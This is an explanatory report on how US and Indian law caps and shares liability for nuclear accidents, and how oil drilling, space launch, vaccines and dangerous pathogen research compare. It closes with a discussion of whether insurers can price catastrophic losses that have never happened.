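| 1957 | $60 million | $500 million from the government | $560 million |
| 1987 | $160 million | $5 million from each reactor | $700 million |
| 1988, after amendment | $160 million | $63 million from each reactor | About $7 billion |
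| 2025 | $500 million | $158 million from each reactor, plus a 5% surcharge | About $16.3 billion |

### Who pays after an accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published the current amounts in July 2025. The steps below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

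1. **Private insurance.** The owner of each site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers offer. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, writes all the policies.
2. **Charges on every reactor.** If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this comes to about $15 billion. Owners pay only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the full charge takes more than six years to collect.
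3. **Surcharge.** If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, it can add 5% to the charge, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. **Congress.** The industry owes nothing more. Congress has committed itself to considering further relief, but the Act does not say where the money would come from.

If an accident did $30 billion of harm outside the plant, the insurers would pay $0.5 billion, the owners of the 95 reactors would pay $15 billion, and the surcharge would raise another $0.75 billion. That would leave almost $14 billion for Congress to deal with. The company that had the accident would pay the same amount per reactor as every other owner.

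Under the United States' version of channelling, victims may still sue a supplier, unlike in Japan, but the operator's insurance and the industry's charges cover whoever is liable. Reitze and Rowe pointed out that this could include a careless airline whose plane hit a reactor. Ordinary home and business policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family near a nuclear plant can't claim on its own insurance.

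Operators have to give up most of their legal defences only if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a large release of radiation likely to do significant harm. No court can review that decision. After a declaration, operators can't argue that the victim was careless or that an act of God caused the release. They also can't rely on a time limit if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause.

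Victims still have to prove that the radiation caused their illness. Reitze and Rowe described a lawsuit by 1,192 people over fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. The court tried 24 representative claims and made awards in ten, for leukaemia and for breast and thyroid cancer. An appeal court later overturned those awards because it found the government immune. A cancer patient suing after a reactor accident would not face that immunity, but would have the same difficulty proving causation.

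### What the insurance premium implies

The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC. If insurers charged only for the risk of paying out the full $500 million, that premium would imply about a 1 in 455 chance of such a loss each year. Their real estimate is presumably much lower, because the premium also has to cover smaller claims, running costs and a return on their capital. At 1 in 455, an accident would exhaust a policy about every eight years across the 58 power reactor sites insured in 2019, but no accident has done so since 1957.

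The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* puts all claims paid by the nuclear insurance pools from 1957 to 2018 at about $522 million, an average of less than $9 million a year. At the 2025 average premium of $1.5 million per site, 58 sites would pay $87 million a year. Inflation explains some of the difference, but insurers also charge for the risk of accidents that have not happened.

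An insurer loses $500 million whether an accident causes $1 billion or $100 billion in harm, so the premium barely reflects how bad an accident could be. In 1957, before the industry had any operating experience, the insurers' limit was $60 million per site. That would be nearly $700 million at 2025 prices, so they cover less now than they did then. Operators have little reason to ask for more coverage, since the law doesn't require it.

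### Payments after Three Mile Island

The Act has had one serious test. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released a small amount of radiation. Representatives of the insurance pools reached nearby Harrisburg the next day and opened an office on 31 March. By 2 April they had advanced money to 2,400 people.

The American Nuclear Society reports that the pools paid about $1.2 million in evacuation expenses to 3,170 claimants and $92,000 in lost wages to 636 people. Under a 1981 settlement, they paid $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. Litigation continued until 2003. Payments totaled about $71 million, including roughly $28 million for legal and other expenses.

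Families got help quickly because they did not have to wait for anyone to establish fault. But the insurers needed only about half of the $140 million of cover available. Nobody has yet had to collect the charge from other reactors' owners or divide an inadequate fund among victims. The NRC also decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the operator never had to waive its defences.

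### The Duke Power case

A year before the accident, the Supreme Court had upheld the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*, reversing a 1977 federal district court ruling. People living near two planned plants in the Carolinas had argued that the Act took away their right to full compensation. The district court agreed. According to the summary in *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, it found that the $560 million limit bore no rational relation to the possible harm, encouraged owners to be irresponsible, and gave victims nothing adequate in return for the rights they lost.

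The Supreme Court rejected all three. It said that Congress could choose a limit to promote nuclear power, especially as an accident exceeding $560 million seemed very unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one happened. The Court also reasoned that safety depended on federal licensing, which the cap did not change, and that a utility would lose heavily in any serious accident. It thought a guaranteed fund and the waiver of defences were a fair exchange for the right to sue a company that might be unable to pay.

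The justices asked only whether Congress had acted rationally. They did not decide whether $560 million was enough or whether regulators could fully replace the incentive the cap removed.

### How large is the subsidy?

The cap saves operators the cost of insuring against harm above the limit. Benjamin Zycher argued in 1992 that this was not an actual subsidy, since no accident had ever exceeded the limit. The economist Anthony Heyes disagreed in an article published by the Cato Institute (2002). He wrote that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him financially whether or not he crashed.

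If an accident causes harm *q* and the cap is *C*, the uncovered harm is *max(q − C, 0)*. The subsidy is the probability-weighted average of this amount over all possible accidents, plus whatever insurers would add for their costs. Nobody has a large enough record of accidents to calculate that average.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer the expected harm above the cap from the premium for the first $160 million of insurance, which reflects accidents of ordinary size, and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve, the log-logistic distribution, to both numbers and used it to calculate the expected harm.

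In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected a mistake in Dubin and Rothwell's estimates of the subsidy. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the premium covered only accidents doing less than $160 million of total harm, but insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. Because the same premium covers more accidents, accidents must be rarer than Dubin and Rothwell had estimated. The correction cut the subsidy estimates by a factor of four to ten.

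| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, $560 million cap | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, $7 billion cap | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, $560 million cap | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, $7 billion cap | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | About $600,000 |

The last figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), which compares the costs of new power plants. The office left the extra insurance out of its main calculation and estimated separately that it would add less than 1% to the cost of nuclear electricity. In 1975 the General Accounting Office made an even lower estimate of the cost of additional insurance, $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor per year in 2001 dollars, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

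The estimates differ so much because a premium for the first layer of insurance is consistent with almost any distribution of larger losses. Suppose the $1.1 million premium in 2025 reflected a 1 in 455 yearly chance of an accident that caused exactly $500 million of harm. The cap would then be worth nothing to the operator, because no accident would reach it. If the same 1 in 455 chance were of a $50 billion accident, the expected harm above the cap would be $74 million a year, yet the insurers would charge the same premium. If the yearly chance of the $50 billion accident were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm above the cap would be about $340,000 a year.

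An expert estimate of the worst case settles less than one might expect. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, reported the American input as 8 chances in 10 million per year of an accident costing $10 billion or more. Multiplying that probability by $10 billion gives only $8,000 a year, so nearly all of the $13.3 million must come from parts of the curve for which neither the insurers nor the NRC had supplied a number.

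The same article applied the method to a reactor in Ontario. With the probability of the worst case set at one in a million, raising the assumed harm from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the subsidy from $0.67 million to $164 million a year, in Canadian dollars. But making a $10 billion accident ten times more likely increased the subsidy only from $14.7 million to $16.3 million. Expected harm should normally rise in proportion to probability, so this small increase is a reason to distrust the curve.

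Heyes later doubted both sets of estimates. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true risk and has set the right premium. He wrote that no such person exists, and called this "symmetric ignorance". His own guess was 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $40 million to $2.4 billion a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time. Even his lowest figure was well above the estimates he had co-written. The cap is clearly worth something to operators, but nobody has measured how much.

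### Does the cap make plants less safe?

The present scheme leaves the owner of a single reactor with little liability for harm outside the plant. After a $10 billion accident, the insurers would pay $0.5 billion and the owner about $100 million, or 1% of the total. The owners of the other 94 reactors would pay the rest. Heyes and Liston-Heyes noted that once the harm exceeds the cap, the owner saves nothing in damages by stopping the accident from getting worse.

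As Solomon and colleagues argued, an operator would also lose the reactor. It could lose its reputation too, and would have to pay to clean up the site. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage on site. Heyes accepted that these losses were large, but they are far below the $100 billion that a worst-case accident might cost. He found little or no hard evidence on whether the cap had made plants less safe, and he was sceptical that regulators could make up for the lost incentive.

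Every owner pays for an accident at any plant, so each has a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect and grade each plant. The teams include staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage at the plants themselves and considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums, so the owner of a poorly run plant can pay more even without an accident.

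INPO can also put pressure on a company's management. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severely critical report, and the company's top executives soon left. But INPO had already been criticising the plant for years, and conditions had not improved enough.

Price-Anderson probably did not create this system. When the utilities founded INPO in 1979, the most an owner could owe for someone else's accident was $5 million per reactor. The utilities more likely acted out of fear that another accident would bring stricter regulation or close the whole industry. Today's charge gives owners, especially the largest, a much stronger financial reason to keep INPO going. An owner of 20 reactors would owe up to $3.3 billion after any major accident in the country.

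### Are victims better off?

Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act argue that victims might collect less without it. A utility that lost its main asset in an accident might go bankrupt, leaving victims with only the private insurance. That insurance was $160 million in 1987, and for this reason some environmental groups told Congress that a heavily revised Act could benefit the public. The Act now makes a hundred times that amount available, and one federal court handles all the claims.

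Critics respond that the fund is still too small for a severe accident. In a 2021 report to Congress, the NRC gave estimates of off-site costs from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The industry's $16.3 billion would more than cover the lowest estimate but would cover less than a third of the highest. Most of that money is also only a promise to pay over six years. Earth Track, which monitors energy subsidies, points out that delayed payments are worth less and that the fund shrinks as reactors close.

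The cap applies to the accident as a whole, so each victim gets less when there are more victims. According to the lawyer Kolasa in *Arguments Against the Price Anderson Act*, about 8 million people live within 50 miles of the Dresden plant in Illinois. If all of them had equal claims, each would get about $2,000 from the full $16.3 billion. Earlier claimants could also use up the money before people who became ill decades later made their claims. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring a court-approved plan before more than 15% of the fund is spent.

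Compensation for damage above the cap depends on Congress. Reitze and Rowe reported that in the 1980s Frederick Bernthal, then a Nuclear Regulatory Commission commissioner, thought Congress was highly unlikely to make taxpayers pay. Congress might be more generous after a disaster, but victims would have no right to the money.

### The 2024 renewal

The NRC recommended extending the Price-Anderson Act for only ten years because companies were beginning to deploy new types of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In March 2024, Congress extended it for 40 years, until the end of 2065. Reactors licensed before the Act expires keep their protection for as long as they operate.

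Small reactors show why the NRC wanted an earlier review. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts do not pay the charge after someone else's accident, and their total liability is still capped at $560 million, the figure Congress chose in 1957. The Congressional Research Service gave the example of a plant designed by NuScale, with six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. One policy of up to $74 million would cover the whole plant, and the federal government would pay any further claims up to the $560 million cap.

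### India's 2025 law

India used a different rule for suppliers. Its 2010 liability law capped what operators owed but let them recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident. Memories of the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal had made legislators reluctant to protect foreign companies. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* briefing describes the resulting exposure for suppliers as open-ended and a key reason foreign reactor companies hesitated to enter the Indian market.

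Parliament replaced that law in December 2025 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. The act also ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power (Sharma, 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). An operator can now recover from a supplier only if a written contract provides for it or if someone caused the damage intentionally.

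| | United States | India under the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's maximum for one accident | About $16.3 billion for large reactors | About $11 million to $340 million, depending on the size of the reactor |
| Who pays it | The site's insurers and the owners of all large reactors | The operator |
| Harm above the maximum | Congress decides | The government pays, within an overall limit of 300 million Special Drawing Rights (a little over $400 million) |
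| Suppliers | The operator's cover protects them | The operator can recover from them only by contract or for intentional harm |

India's highest liability cap, for reactors above 3,600 megawatts of thermal power, is 30 billion rupees, double the 2010 figure, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025). But the cap for reactors of 150 megawatts or less is only 1 billion rupees, a fifteenth of the old limit for a power reactor. Down To Earth's *New nuclear law rewrites liability rules, opens private investment* reported that the government, not the operator, is liable when a grave natural disaster causes the accident. An operator hit by a tsunami like the one at Fukushima might therefore owe nothing.

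India's experience supports the claim that suppliers will stay away if they face large and uncertain liability. It is weaker evidence that operators need such low caps, because until 2025 Indian law barred private companies from running nuclear plants. Under the American scheme, the industry is liable for almost 50 times as much as India's highest cap, and American companies still run more than 90 reactors.

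## How do oil drilling, space launch, vaccines and dangerous biological research share the cost of disaster?

Price-Anderson is one of several American laws that limit what an industry pays for the harm it causes. Congress has also capped damages for offshore oil spills, promised to pay for part of the harm from a rocket crash, and replaced most lawsuits against vaccine makers with a compensation fund. Research on dangerous viruses has no scheme of its own, but three researchers proposed one in 2017.

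### Oil spills

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Under the act, the company responsible for a leaking offshore well pays first, whether or not it was careless. It owes the whole cost of removing the oil, but Congress capped what it owes for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million per spill.

The cap stayed there for 24 years. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), part of the Interior Department, now adjusts it for inflation. BOEM (2014) raised it to $133.65 million, and BOEM (2023) to $167.8 million. BOEM cannot raise the cap by more than inflation unless Congress passes a new law.

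Claimants can seek payment for losses above the cap from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress financed mainly through a tax on oil. In 2010 the tax was eight cents a barrel, and the fund could spend up to $1 billion on one spill.

A company loses the liability cap if it or its contractor caused the spill through gross negligence (extreme carelessness), wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to help clean it up. So the company is strictly liable for damage up to the cap, and above the cap it faces something close to a negligence rule.

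On 20 April 2010 a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP, the well's main owner, announced that it would not rely on the $75 million cap on liability for damages, and in June it agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. It may have given up little, because the cap does not apply in cases of gross negligence, and in 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent. In 2015 BP agreed to pay the federal government and five states $20.8 billion, and by 2018 it put its total costs at about $65 billion. Much of that was for clean-up and penalties, which the cap does not limit, but $75 million is about 0.1% of the total.

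BP's shares lost more than half their value in the ten weeks after the blowout, so a large oil company has a strong reason to avoid such an accident even with a cap on its liability. A small driller has less to lose. Federal law requires the operator of a well in federal waters to prove it can pay at least $35 million, and regulators can demand proof of up to $150 million. If a company with little more than that had owned the well, it would have gone bankrupt, and other people would have borne most of the $65 billion cost. The Gulf's fishermen and hotel owners recovered as much as they did because BP was one of the largest companies in the world.

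### Space launches

After a rocket accident, the launch company's insurer pays first. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, sets the required insurance for each launch at the "maximum probable loss". It explained how it calculates this amount in a report to Congress (FAA, 2021).

The FAA uses computer simulations of thousands of ways in which a rocket could fail during its flight. Each simulation predicts where the debris would land and how many people it would kill or seriously injure, and each has a probability. Adding these up gives the chance of one or more casualties, two or more, and so on. A similar curve covers damage to buildings. The FAA then looks for the loss *L* at which

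*P(loss to third parties > L) = 1 in 10 million*.

Suppose the simulations show a 1 in 10 million chance of more than ten casualties. The FAA values each casualty at $3 million, so the company needs $30 million of cover for casualties, plus cover for property damage. The FAA has used the $3 million figure since 1988, when juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident. Consultants later recommended roughly doubling the figure.

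The threshold for damage to the government's own property is 1 in 100,000, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility* (2006). The same rules cap compulsory insurance at $500 million for third parties and $100 million for government property, or at the most that insurers offer at a reasonable price if that is less.

The federal government pays the next layer, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion at 2025 prices. The launch company again pays for any harm beyond that. In March 2024 the FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for the third flight of SpaceX's Starship required $500 million of insurance for the flight and $48 million for work on the ground beforehand. If that flight had crashed and caused $6 billion of harm to third parties, the bill would have been split roughly as follows.

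| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | SpaceX's insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Government indemnity | Taxpayers, if Congress provides the money | $4 billion |
| Everything above | SpaceX | $1.5 billion |

The second payment is less certain than it appears in the table. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, allows payment only if Congress has already set money aside or passes a law afterwards. The President must send Congress a compensation plan of no more than $1.5 billion, and the clause that sets this limit does not adjust it for inflation. The government does not pay for harm the company caused by wilful misconduct.

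But insurance for an orbital launch may lapse about a month after the flight. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government is responsible for later claims from the first dollar, again up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. Congress made this indemnity temporary but has kept renewing it, most recently until September 2028, as SpaceNews reported.

The government has this role partly because treaties already make the United States liable if a rocket launched from its territory damages another country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). American companies also compete with foreign ones whose governments offer similar protection.

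If the simulations are right, this protection costs taxpayers an average of at most $400 per launch, because there is a 1 in 10 million chance that claims exceed the insurance, and taxpayers would then pay at most $4 billion. That figure does not apply to Starship. Its required insurance was capped by law at $500 million, so the loss at the 1 in 10 million threshold may have been higher. The FAA required only $30 million of insurance for a flight of SpaceX's smaller Falcon 9 from Kennedy Space Center.

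The threshold also doesn't depend on how bad the rarest accidents would be. Two rockets could each have a 1 in 10 million chance of doing more than $100 million of harm, but the worst accident might cost $200 million for one and $20 billion for the other. Both would need the same insurance. The calculation generally leaves out toxic clouds and distant blast damage, because separate safety rules are supposed to prevent them.

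Once harm reaches $500 million, the launch company pays nothing for the next $4 billion, so liability gives it little reason to limit the damage from a large accident. An accident would still destroy its rocket, and the FAA could suspend its licence. Nobody has measured whether the indemnity makes launch companies less careful. The FAA reported that no launch or re-entry had ever caused a third-party casualty, so there are no claims to use in checking the simulations or the companies' behaviour.

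### Vaccines

Vaccines have a long record of injuries and claims. In the early 1980s American parents brought so many lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine that several makers stopped producing it. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Vaccine makers pay a levy of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, so they pay $2.25 for a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The levy goes into a trust fund, which compensates people injured by vaccines whether or not the maker was at fault.

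An injured person has to apply to the fund before suing. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1986 law also bars lawsuits claiming that a maker should have designed a safer vaccine. The fund pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death, but has no fixed limit for medical care. The total for all victims has no limit either, and Congress could raise the levy if the fund ran short.

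The scheme makes it easier to prove causation. If an injury appears on an official list and began within the listed time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that runs the scheme, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine was responsible.

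By August 2026 the fund had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360. Successful petitioners received about $380,000 on average. The fund spent about 13 cents on lawyers for every dollar it paid to petitioners, not counting the cost of running the scheme and its court. Shavell's estimates for ordinary lawsuits are a dollar or more for every dollar paid.

The long record also makes the levy easy to set. Between 2006 and 2024, makers distributed about 5.7 billion doses in the United States, and roughly two people received compensation for every million doses. Over about the same period the fund paid out $3.7 billion, or 66 cents a dose, which a levy of 75 cents per disease covers.

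Every maker pays the same rate per dose, so a company that spent $50 million on making its vaccine less likely to cause injuries would pay no less than a competitor that spent nothing. Makers can still face lawsuits over contaminated batches and some other failures, but the regulator that approves vaccines is mostly responsible for keeping badly designed ones off the market.

Makers of emergency products have even more protection. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, the health secretary can declare an emergency and make companies immune from lawsuits over the vaccines, drugs and devices used against it, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. People who are hurt can apply for compensation from a separate scheme, whose results appear in HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

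| | Ordinary vaccines | Emergency products |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Levy on each dose | Congress |
| Claims decided | 26,670 since 1988 | 8,004 since 2010 |
| Claims found eligible | 13,310 | 149, of which 90 had received money by June 2026 |
| Lawyers' fees | The fund pays them | The applicant pays them |

Half of the decided claims succeeded in the first scheme and fewer than 2% in the second. Some emergency claims may have been weaker, since most involved COVID-19 products and many people filed on their own. But nearly four-fifths of the denials were because applicants had missed the one-year deadline, had not sent the required records or had used a product outside the scheme, rather than because of medical causation. Most applicants lost the right to sue because of the immunity and received no money from the scheme.

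### Research on dangerous pathogens

In 2012 two research groups published experiments in which they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. The virus often kills the people it infects. Supporters expected such work to help prevent a pandemic by improving surveillance and vaccines, but opponents feared that an accident could start one. The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 and commissioned Gryphon Scientific to weigh the risks against the benefits. Gryphon estimated the risk of accidents in numbers but could describe the benefits only in words.

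*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed estimating the expected harm from a research project and adding it to the project's cost. If a $1 million experiment imposed an expected $2 million of harm on the public, reviewers would treat it as a $3 million experiment and ask whether it was still worth funding. Reviewers already compare projects with uncertain benefits, so they would not need to put a dollar value on the knowledge gained.

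Either an insurer or a public body would still have to estimate the risk. The government could make laboratories strictly liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance, with the insurer setting the price. The insurer would pay for damage up to a ceiling negotiated between the government and the industry. The public would bear the rest, since a pandemic could bankrupt even the largest insurers. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and charge the laboratory a fee.

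The researchers expected insurers to judge risk more honestly than a public body under political pressure, because a wrong price would cost them money. Insurers could also offer lower premiums to laboratories with better equipment. But the market would be small, and an insurer might spend more on modeling the risk than it could earn from selling the policies. A fee would also work for deliberate misuse, where courts could not easily connect an attack to the published paper that helped the attacker. Gryphon had concluded that the risk from misuse was at least as large as the risk from accidents.

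A laboratory that causes an outbreak may pay nothing for the harm it does to others. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at the Pirbright research site in England. Nobody could show which party had been negligent, so the government paid for slaughtering the animals, and farmers lost business.

Laboratories might also hide near misses if reporting them raised their insurance premiums, and other laboratories would then not learn from the mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues suggested forbidding insurers to raise premiums after such reports. That would encourage reporting, but it would stop insurers from using some of their best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous.

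The larger difficulty is how much experts disagree about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two H5N1 experiments, replied in 2015 that work in his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Much of the gap arose because Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of high-security laboratories, while Fouchier took account of his laboratory's extra precautions.

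A regulator can turn these estimates into a fee by charging $9.6 million per expected death, the value that the US Department of Transportation placed on preventing a death when it judged safety measures in 2016. Even the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby gives a fee of about $19 billion per laboratory per year, which would end the research. Fouchier's estimate gives a fee of less than $30,000 a year for a pandemic that killed 100 million people, an amount hardly any funder would notice.

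Better data could narrow this range. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the Gryphon assessment, called for basic research on how laboratory accidents happen. Until someone does that research, an insurer or a public body would have to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of more than 600,000.

### Why the arrangements differ

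| | Is the harm bounded? | Past losses | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil | Yes, though a large spill can cost tens of billions of dollars | Many small spills and a few very large ones | Mostly the company and its customers |
| Space launch | Yes, by the number of people and buildings the debris could hit | No third-party casualties | The company and its customers, including the government |
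| Vaccines | Usually, because most injuries affect one person at a time | Thousands of compensated injuries | The person vaccinated and everyone that person would have infected |
| Pathogen research | No | Laboratory escapes, but no undisputed pandemic from such experiments | Potentially everyone, if the research helps prevent a pandemic |

Past losses matter most for setting the price of insuring a risk. A vaccine levy can be based on records of harm from billions of doses. Launch regulators have no casualties to count, but they can simulate accidents because they understand how debris falls and know roughly where people live. Pathogen research has neither a comparable record nor an agreed model, and its worst outcome would cost much more than any fund could cover.

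If an activity benefits the public, that is a better reason to subsidise it than to excuse it from liability. An oil company already earns money from the people who use its oil, so there is little reason for others to subsidise its spills. A vaccine maker or a laboratory receives only part of the value it creates, so charging it for all the harm it causes could stop worthwhile work. Farquhar and colleagues would still charge laboratories for the risk, but would raise research budgets to compensate. Total spending on science could then stay the same, while safer projects would become cheaper relative to dangerous ones.

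## Can insurers price a loss that has never happened?

Farquhar and colleagues wanted insurers to price the risk of laboratory accidents because an insurer that gets the price wrong loses its own money. But insurers normally set prices using records of past losses, and a new technology may have none.

### What makes a risk insurable

Fire insurance shows how insurers price a loss when they have records of past losses. *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage* (Kunreuther 1998) gives the example of 100,000 wooden houses in California that suffer $20 million of fire damage in a year. If next year is similar, the insurer needs $200 per house to pay the claims. Fires in separate houses are mostly independent, so the total changes little from year to year. If each house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down, about 100 will burn, and in 19 years out of 20 the number will be between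 80 and 120.

The conditions that Kousky (2013), in *Revised Risk Assessments and the Insurance Industry*, set out for insurance to work are roughly these:

- Losses happen by chance, and the insurer can verify their size.
- The insurer covers many similar risks that are independent of one another.
- It can estimate the probability and the likely harm, and extremely large losses are negligibly rare.
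- Insured customers don't become much more careless (moral hazard), and the riskiest customers are not the main buyers (adverse selection).
- Customers are willing to pay a price that covers the insurer's costs.

Kunreuther illustrated adverse selection with two equally large groups of customers who could each lose $100. The chance of a loss is 10% in one group and 30% in the other. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone $20, the average expected loss. The safer customers won't pay $20 to cover an expected loss of $10, so only the riskier ones buy, and the insurer loses an average of $10 on each policy. Insurers can also lose money through moral hazard. If customers with a 10% chance of loss pay $10 and then become careless enough to raise it to 30%, the insurer loses an average of $20 on each policy.

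Catastrophes usually fail the second and third conditions, which may make the price too high to meet the last. Kousky treated insurability as a matter of degree, ranging from car accidents, which are easy to insure, to nuclear terrorism, for which there is almost no cover.

### The cost of capital

An insurer has to charge for more than the expected loss. In simplified form,

*premium = pL + e + rK*,

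where *p* is the yearly probability of the loss, *L* is its size and *e* is the insurer's expenses. *K* is the capital the insurer keeps available to pay the claim, and *r* is the extra yearly return investors demand for putting that capital at risk.

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. An insurer that covers only this plant needs $10 billion available every year, because saving that much from $1 million annual premiums would take 10,000 years. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting up that money, the capital costs $800 million a year, and the premium is about 800 times the expected loss.

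Pooling independent risks makes insurance much cheaper. If 100 such plants shared the same $10 billion, it would pay for one accident, and the chance of two or more in a year is about 1 in 20,000. This lets the plants split the cost of the capital, unless one event could strike them all.

| | One plant | 100 independent plants | 100 plants that fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital held | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
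| Cost of capital per plant | $800 million | $8 million | $800 million |
| Expected loss per plant | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Yearly premium per plant, before expenses | $801 million | $9 million | $801 million |

Even if only one accident in ten came from a shared cause, such as a flaw in control software that all 100 plants used, an insurer would still need $1 trillion to be sure of paying every claim.

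Insurers do not have to be that sure. Kousky noted that European rules allow a 0.5% yearly chance of insolvency. On that test alone, an insurer whose only risk was the single plant would need no capital against the accident, because a 1 in 10,000 chance is 0.01%, well below the limit. It could charge little more than $1 million, but it would then be judgment-proof itself, unable to pay for the accident.

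Correlated losses also make an insurer's profits a poor guide to whether its prices are right. From 1993 to 2003, home insurers earned an average return of 25% on their net worth in Florida and 2.8% nationwide. Hurricanes then struck in 2004 and 2005, and including those two years turned the Florida return into a loss of 38.1%. Jaffee and Russell, in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, concluded that private catastrophe insurance fails mainly because insurers cannot arrange enough capital for a large loss, and less because the risks are hard to estimate.

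### What insurers charge when experts disagree

Uncertainty about the probability itself, which economists call ambiguity, raises the price further. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) reports a survey answered by 469 actuaries, the specialists who calculate premiums. They priced a one-year warranty on a computer component that cost $100 to repair. Each actuary received a best estimate of the chance of failure, ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Experts agreed on this estimate in some versions and disagreed widely in others. The components either failed independently or all failed together.

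| Average expected loss as a share of the quoted price | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Components fail independently | 85% | 56% |
| All components fail together | 60% | 36% |

When expected loss makes up 36% of the price, the insurer charges roughly $2.80 for each dollar of expected loss. Six actuaries refused to insure at all, and five of them had been given the version in which experts disagreed and all the components failed together. The charge above expected loss was also proportionally larger for rarer failures.

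Some of the extra charge for ambiguity is consistent with ordinary caution. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a loss at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and the insurer trusts both equally. For a single policy, the insurer should charge the same as if both had said 20%. But with two independent policies, the chance of having to pay on both is 4% if the experts agree on 20% and 5% if they disagree, because if the higher estimate is right, both policies are riskier than expected. When all the components fail together, however, they amount to a single risk. The standard theory of rational choice then predicts no extra charge for ambiguity, but the actuaries added one.

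Notes on the questionnaires suggest that many actuaries set prices by calculating the expected loss and then raising it by an arbitrary factor. One multiplied a $1,000 expected loss by 100/70 and rounded the answer up to $1,450.

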